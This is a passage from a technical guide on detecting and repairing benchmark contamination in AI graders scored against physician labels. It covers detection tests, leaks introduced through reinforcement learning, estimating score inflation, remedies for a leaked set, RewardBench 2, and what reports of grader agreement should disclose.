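A 200-item set will therefore usually miss a leak that adds 6 points to the grader's agreement. Labeling more new items helps only up to a point, because the old set's sampling error remains. With 200 old items and an unlimited number of new ones, the chance of detecting the 86% grader would still be below 70%. If the team decides in advance to look only for a higher score on the old set, it can use a one-sided test, which reduces the requirement from 610 to about 480 items.

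The twin set must also closely match the original in difficulty. If the new items are 3 points harder, a clean grader will appear to have a 3-point leak. Testing a second grader that can't have seen either set would reveal such a mismatch, but its results add noise to the comparison. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, the test needs roughly twice as many items.

### Contamination before and during reinforcement learning

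Most tests based on probabilities assume that the model learned by imitating text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, so the reference answer need not become more probable. This matters for expert sets because developers use the sets' prompts and rubrics in reinforcement learning, as they have with HealthBench.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, added math and logic problems to the reinforcement learning of two 7-billion-parameter models. Five existing contamination tests had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59, close to guessing. Their own test, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem and then to give a different solution, and compares how uncertain the model was at each point in the two answers. A model that earned rewards on the problem in training tends to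 repeat its first approach, so the two patterns of uncertainty are similar.

Self-Critique did better, with average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64, but these are too low to identify individual items. Some of the figures are also uncertain because two of the four problem sets had only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, which gives an AUC near 0.7 a standard error of about 0.09. The test needs token probabilities, though those of the three most likely tokens at each step were enough.

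Reinforcement learning can also make an earlier leak harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that several tests could detect contamination from fine-tuning, but that later reinforcement learning weakened the tests while much of the score inflation remained. For a Qwen model, they put the remaining inflation at about 7 points relative to a clean model without reinforcement learning, and 5 points relative to a clean model with it.

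In the same experiments, adding benchmark questions only during reinforcement learning made no significant difference to scores, at least over short training runs. Longer runs might do more harm. For a model that has been through reinforcement learning, the training records and a fresh twin set are better evidence of leakage than token probabilities.

### When the suspect is a grader

A grader that has been trained on the set's questions can still give valid results if it hasn't learned the physicians' verdicts, so evidence that it was exposed to the questions is only a reason to investigate further. A test based on the questions can also miss leaked verdicts. Developers often fine-tune a grader to predict only the verdict, and Sander and colleagues acknowledge that training only on answers bypasses the watermark they place in the questions. The team should therefore aim each test at the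 verdicts and any explanations the physicians wrote for them.

| Test | Change for a grader |
|---|---|
| Membership and dataset inference | Measure the probability of the official verdict and the physicians' comments, given the item; label the private comparison items too |
| Exchangeability | Expect little from it if the grader trained on shuffled, separate items |
| Prompting for memorized text | Ask for the physicians' comments, not the question |
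| Planted triggers | Use at least ten, since there are only two verdicts |
| Watermarks | Put them in the written comments as well as the questions |
| Fresh twin set | Compare agreement with physicians, not the policy model's score |

A verdict of "accept" or "reject" contains very little information, so matching one label is almost no evidence that a grader has seen the set. Reproducing mistakes in the labels is stronger evidence. Suppose a later review finds 20 clear errors in the original labels, and graders built before the set existed reproduce such errors 30% of the time. A new grader that reproduces 12 of the 20 would be suspicious, because a grader that had not seen the set would reproduce 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The team should therefore keep a copy of the original labels when it corrects them.

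A grader's explanations are a less reliable clue, because graders often give flawed critiques for correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that this happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A poor explanation therefore doesn't show that a grader memorized the verdict. Flawed critiques would be evidence of a leak only if they accompanied correct verdicts much more often on the old items than on fresh ones.

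A team that built the grader itself can usually skip these inferences, because the prompt, fine-tuning files and consultation log give direct evidence of whether the labels went into the grader.

### Why a negative result does not show that a set is clean

A test that finds no leak may have been too weak to detect one. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that its grader memorized 60 labels and a 70% chance that it is clean. The team compares the grader's scores on the 200 old items and 200 new ones, and finds that it does not score significantly higher on the old items. A contaminated grader would get this result 64% of the time, and a clean one 97.5% of the time. The probability of a leak therefore falls only to (0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.975), or 22%.

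Most tests also look for only one kind of trace. The exchangeability test can miss a file that the model trained on once, and it can't detect paraphrases of separate items. A search for memorized text can miss a model that learned the right verdicts without learning the wording. Tests based on text or markers can't detect that developers chose the grader because it scored well on the set. Running several tests can detect more kinds of leakage, but it produces more false alarms. Six independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly flag a clean model 26% of the time, so the team should set a stricter threshold for each.

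The team can check how well its test detects leaks by creating one on purpose, as Oren and colleagues did. It could fine-tune several copies of an open-weight grader on 50 labeled items that it no longer needs to protect, mixed into a realistic amount of other data. Running the test on each copy would show how often it catches a leak of that size. If it usually misses the deliberate leak, a pass would be almost no evidence that the real grader hasn't seen the held-out set.

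## Repairing or replacing a set that has leaked

A team that finds a leak has to decide how far it can trust its past results and which items it can still use. Suppose the team tested a grader on all 200 of its physician-labeled items and reported 85.4% agreement. It later searches the data that another group had used to fine-tune the grader and finds 60 of the items there, with their labels.

### What to do first

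The order of the decisions matters, because people go on relying on a bad number until someone withdraws it.

1. Find out what leaked and whom it reached. The team should date the leak, work out whether it included prompts, answers, rubrics, labels or scores, and list every grader and policy model trained since then. The list should include models trained on the outputs of exposed ones.
2. Stop using the affected figures. These include the grader's agreement and any policy model's score that the team corrected with the grader's error rates.
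3. Estimate the inflation. This may take weeks and may not give a clear answer, which is why it comes after the withdrawal.
4. Keep, shrink, demote or retire the set.

The number of leaked labels immediately gives a rough upper limit on how much the leak inflated the score. In the earlier example, a grader that is 80% accurate gains 6 points by memorizing all 60 leaked labels. If only ten labels had leaked, the limit would be 1 point, which may be too little to change any decision.

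| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Keep the set | The leak did not reach the grader or model under test, or was too small to matter |
| Shrink it to the clean items | The team knows which items leaked, trusts its search and has enough items left |
| Demote it to tuning data | Nobody can tell which items leaked, or developers have read them, but the labels are still good |
| Retire it | The labels are wrong or out of date |

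### Estimating the inflation

The simplest estimate compares the leaked items with the rest. The grader agrees with the physicians on 98% of the 60 leaked items and 80% of the other 140, which gives the headline figure:

0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80 = 85.4%

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) defines the estimated performance gain as the score on the full set minus the score on the clean items, which here is 5.4 points. This measure depends on how many items leaked. If only two had leaked, the same 18-point gap between leaked and clean items would have raised the full-set score by just 0.2 points.

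The gap has a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 140) = 0.038, or 3.8 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The inflation is 0.3 times the gap, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 8 points. The clean score is less certain, since with 140 items its interval runs from 73% to 87%, which includes the old headline score. The team can therefore be confident that the leaked items raised its score, even though it does not know the grader's true agreement very precisely.

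The 2024 paper also uses the gain to compare contamination detectors, assuming that a larger gain means the detector and cutoff describe contamination better. A team shouldn't choose its own cutoff this way, because the largest of several gains is partly due to luck, and a detector that mostly flagged easy items would also produce a large gain.

### Why the clean items may still mislead

Leaked items may have been easier to begin with. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. For example, Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are easy.

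The remedy in *Excess Separability* is to measure each item's difficulty with reference models that predate the set or have verified clean training data. The team could run graders from before the leak on both the leaked and unleaked items. Suppose these graders agree with the physicians on 88% of the 60 leaked items and 80% of the rest. If the leaked items would also have been 8 points easier for the new grader without the leak, only 10 of the 18 points come from the leak, and the inflation is 3 points instead of 5.4. The new grader's true agreement on the full mix of items would be 82.4%, so its clean score of 80% is slightly too low. With a single older grader, the 10-point figure has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the team should use several.

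*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise argues that contamination leaves the remaining valid signal concentrated in the hardest items. Those items may be good for distinguishing between strong graders, but they are a poor sample of ordinary work.

Missed leaks bias the result in the opposite direction, making the grader's agreement with the experts look too high. If the search catches 80% of leaked items and found 60, it missed about 15, which are still among the 140 items treated as clean. If the grader also matches the expert labels on 98% of those 15, its agreement on the other 125 is about 78%.

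A leak can also affect items that never leaked. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained two small models on the published wording of half the problems in a 120-item arithmetic bank, then measured how much better the models did on published wordings than on fresh ones. In one model, this advantage rose by 2 points compared with training on related problems, but it was no larger on the leaked half than on the other half, so comparing the two halves would have missed the effect. The effect was small, and the second model's results were too noisy to confirm it.

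Comparing accuracy on leaked and clean items becomes circular if the team identifies the leaked items by the grader's own behavior, such as unusual confidence, instead of by searching the training data. According to *Excess Separability*, measuring accuracy on the same items used to fit a detector based on that behavior will produce a gap even without contamination. The team would have to fit the detector on some items and compare accuracy on others.

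Removing faulty items along with the leaked ones can hide the inflation. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dropping flawed tasks raised models' average scores on all five benchmarks it rescored. Suppose the team also drops ten clean items with wrong labels, and the grader had matched two of those labels. Agreement on the remaining 130 items is 110/130, or 84.6%, so the leak seems to have raised agreement by less than a point. The team should report the two corrections separately, and whoever looks for wrong labels shouldn't know which items the grader missed.

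### Using a leaked set for other graders

A leak spoils the set only for the graders and models it reached. All 200 items can still test a grader that the team froze before the leak, provided nobody used scores on those items to choose that grader.

The set may still help to compare two graders that have both memorized the same 60 labels. Those items add equally to both scores, although a true difference of 5 points will appear as only 3.5. Uneven exposure is a bigger problem, because the leaked grader's inflated score of 85.4% would beat that of a clean grader that truly agrees with the physicians 83% of the time.

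Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, argue that exposure is usually shared across models. They ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Deliberately contaminated models did move. One fell 17 places on a set of arithmetic problems when scored on paraphrases.

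This is decent evidence about public leaderboards, but paraphrases are a weak reference. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four small models on 100 leaked arithmetic questions each. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on unseen paraphrases, relative to questions that hadn't leaked. They estimate that about 76% of the benefit carries over to paraphrases (95% interval 50% to 113%), so leakage would raise a model in both of Xiao and Cheng's rankings. Xiao and Cheng's check against newly written questions is more convincing, with a correlation of 0.972 overall, though only 0.862 on HellaSwag, one of the four benchmarks.

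The 47 models also varied widely in ability. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, an uneven advantage had to reach about 16 points before the ranking changed much. Two versions of a grader may differ by only 2 or 3 points, so a much smaller leak could reverse their order. The team can use a leaked set for a rough comparison of old graders, but not to choose between close candidates with different training data.

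### Comparing the remedies

Rewording the leaked items takes little physician time but repairs little, as the arithmetic experiment shows. Opoku and Banahene also tested science questions, and one model kept a 24-point advantage on leaked questions even after they had reworded both the question and its answer options. They cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who tested 20 ways of updating benchmarks and found that none that preserved the questions' meaning gave significantly more protection across all the benchmarks.

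The following estimates assume that two physicians each spend 10 minutes judging an item, that settling disagreements adds 5 minutes on average, and that writing a new question takes 20 minutes. A new item then takes 45 minutes of physician time. Checking whether a suspected match is a real leak takes another 3 minutes per item.

| Remedy | Physician time | Resulting test | Standard error at 80% agreement |
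|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore on clean items | 3 hours | 140 items | 3.4 points |
| Demote the old set to tuning data | None | None until new items arrive | Not applicable |
| Open a sealed reserve | 60 hours, spent in advance | 80 items | 4.5 points |
| Replace 50 items every quarter | 150 hours a year | 200 items, some possibly leaked | 2.8 points |
| Commission a new set | 150 hours | 200 items | 2.8 points |

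Rescoring is the right first step because it takes very little work, but the 140 remaining items may have been in the same files as the 60 that leaked, so the team should be reluctant to rely on them for long. Demoting the set preserves much of the value of the old labels because developers can now read all 200 items to improve the grader. Judging those items took about 83 hours under these assumptions.

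A sealed reserve gives the team an immediate replacement for a leaked set. The team should pick its items at random from the same batch as the main set, store them separately, and write down in advance what would justify opening them. Nobody should send the items to an outside company's model until the reserve is opened. The items can become outdated as medical guidance changes, so a physician should reread them before use, which might take 7 hours.

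A reserve of never-published items is better for replacing a test than for proving that a leak occurred. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits that use such a reserve to allow for ordinary differences between wordings. Their strict rule detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of audits with 200 suspect arithmetic questions and 60 private ones, and in 58% of audits with 800 and 200.

Rotation limits the damage from unnoticed leaks, since no item stays in use for more than a year. But it works slowly. If all 200 items leak today, 150 of them will still be in the test after the next 50 are replaced. Each replacement may also make the set harder or easier, and a score on 50 new items has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is too large to show whether they are as difficult as the old ones. When comparing graders from different quarters, the team should rerun the older one on the current items.

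A new set needs checking before anyone relies on it. When OpenAI retired the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The team could start with a pilot of 20 items, which would take 15 hours. If 30% of the items were faulty, the pilot would contain about six bad ones, enough to reveal a problem with the instructions before the physicians wrote the other 180.

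To repair the leak of 60 labels, the team could rescore the current grader on the 140 clean items, move the leaked items to the tuning part, and save the reserve for the next grader. It could then commission 80 new items to refill the reserve, which would take another 60 hours.

### How much of RewardBench 2's lower scores comes from harder items

Prompts from RewardBench, a test of graders, turned up in Skywork's training data. The test's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used benchmarks. Leading graders scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the original.

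The new test is also harder, so that drop doesn't measure contamination. Guessing scores 50% on the original's pairs of answers but 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where a grader has to pick the one good answer out of four. If a grader gets 90% of paired comparisons right, and its comparisons of the good answer with each of the other three are independent, it will pick the good answer 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Real comparisons aren't independent, because all three involve the same good answer, so the actual drop would be somewhat smaller than 17 points. Still, the format alone could account for much of the difference. Malik and colleagues also chose difficult subjects, such as following precise instructions, on which many leading graders score below 50%.

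They did not tune their own graders to do well on RewardBench 2, which makes those graders a useful comparison. Apart from three deliberately weak ones, the 14 graders scored 15 to 27 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, and 19 points lower on average. Seven of the 14 had trained on Skywork's data, and their scores fell by about 18 points on average, compared with about 20 for the other seven. If memorized prompts were the main cause, the Skywork group should have fallen further.

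Skywork's own larger grader shows the same pattern. It fell by 18 points, from 93.8 to 75.8, and the version trained on the corrected dataset fell by 19.

Some evidence suggests that developers had overfitted to the original. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' graders than for their own, and suggest that those developers may have optimized for the first version. But those graders also differ more in design, which could weaken the correlation without any overfitting. Harder items probably explain most of the 20 points, but how much contamination contributed is unknown. Measuring that would require new items in the original two-answer format and of the same difficulty.

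Malik and colleagues also checked whether the new scores predict how well graders perform in use. They had each of 113 graders pick the best of 16 answers from a language model, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the graders' benchmark scores. The scores were a much poorer guide to which grader would work best in reinforcement learning. A team replacing its set should likewise test whether scores on the new set predict how well a grader does the job it will be used for.

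### What a report of agreement should include

A reader can't judge an agreement figure without knowing how the set was built and protected. The table shows, with invented details, what the team might publish after its leak.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Two physicians judged each of 200 items; a third settled disagreements |
| Dates | Physicians finished labeling in February; the other group froze the grader in June |
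| Access | Four employees and the physicians; one outside company received the prompts and answers under terms that forbid training |
| Consultations | One comparison of six graders, then four yes-or-no replies |
| Overlap checks | Word matching and a search for paraphrases found 60 items in the fine-tuning data; the base model's training data was unavailable |
| Agreement | 85.4% on all 200 items; 80% on the 140 with no match (95% interval 73% to 87%) |

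The team should also report agreement separately for the answers physicians accepted and those they rejected, and state what it could not check, such as the base model's training data.

Current reporting often falls well short of this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how fully they described their test conditions. Eight papers on AI agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. One person scored the papers in a single pass. The scale covers matters such as software and settings, not leakage, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well developers report leaks.

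Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would include the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken to limit leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing how the company had built or checked it. The argument applies at least as strongly to graders, since a company can use one unreliable grader to score many models.

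The main objection to disclosure is that it can expose the set. If the team names the public dataset in which it found 60 items, anyone can search that dataset for medical questions and recover some of them. Detailed scores can also reveal labels. Suppose the team publishes how many of the grader's verdicts match the physicians' labels on 140 items, then drops one disputed item and publishes the number for the remaining 139. Anyone who knows the dropped item and the grader's verdict on it can work out the physicians' label.

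This is a good reason to withhold item-level results while a set is in use, but not the dates, the number of consultations or the two agreement figures. The team can give the full log to an outside auditor, and rotation also lets it publish items once it has retired them. Secure computing may eventually allow closer checks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks. Such an environment could help protect the files during a test, but the team would still have to limit how many scores it releases.
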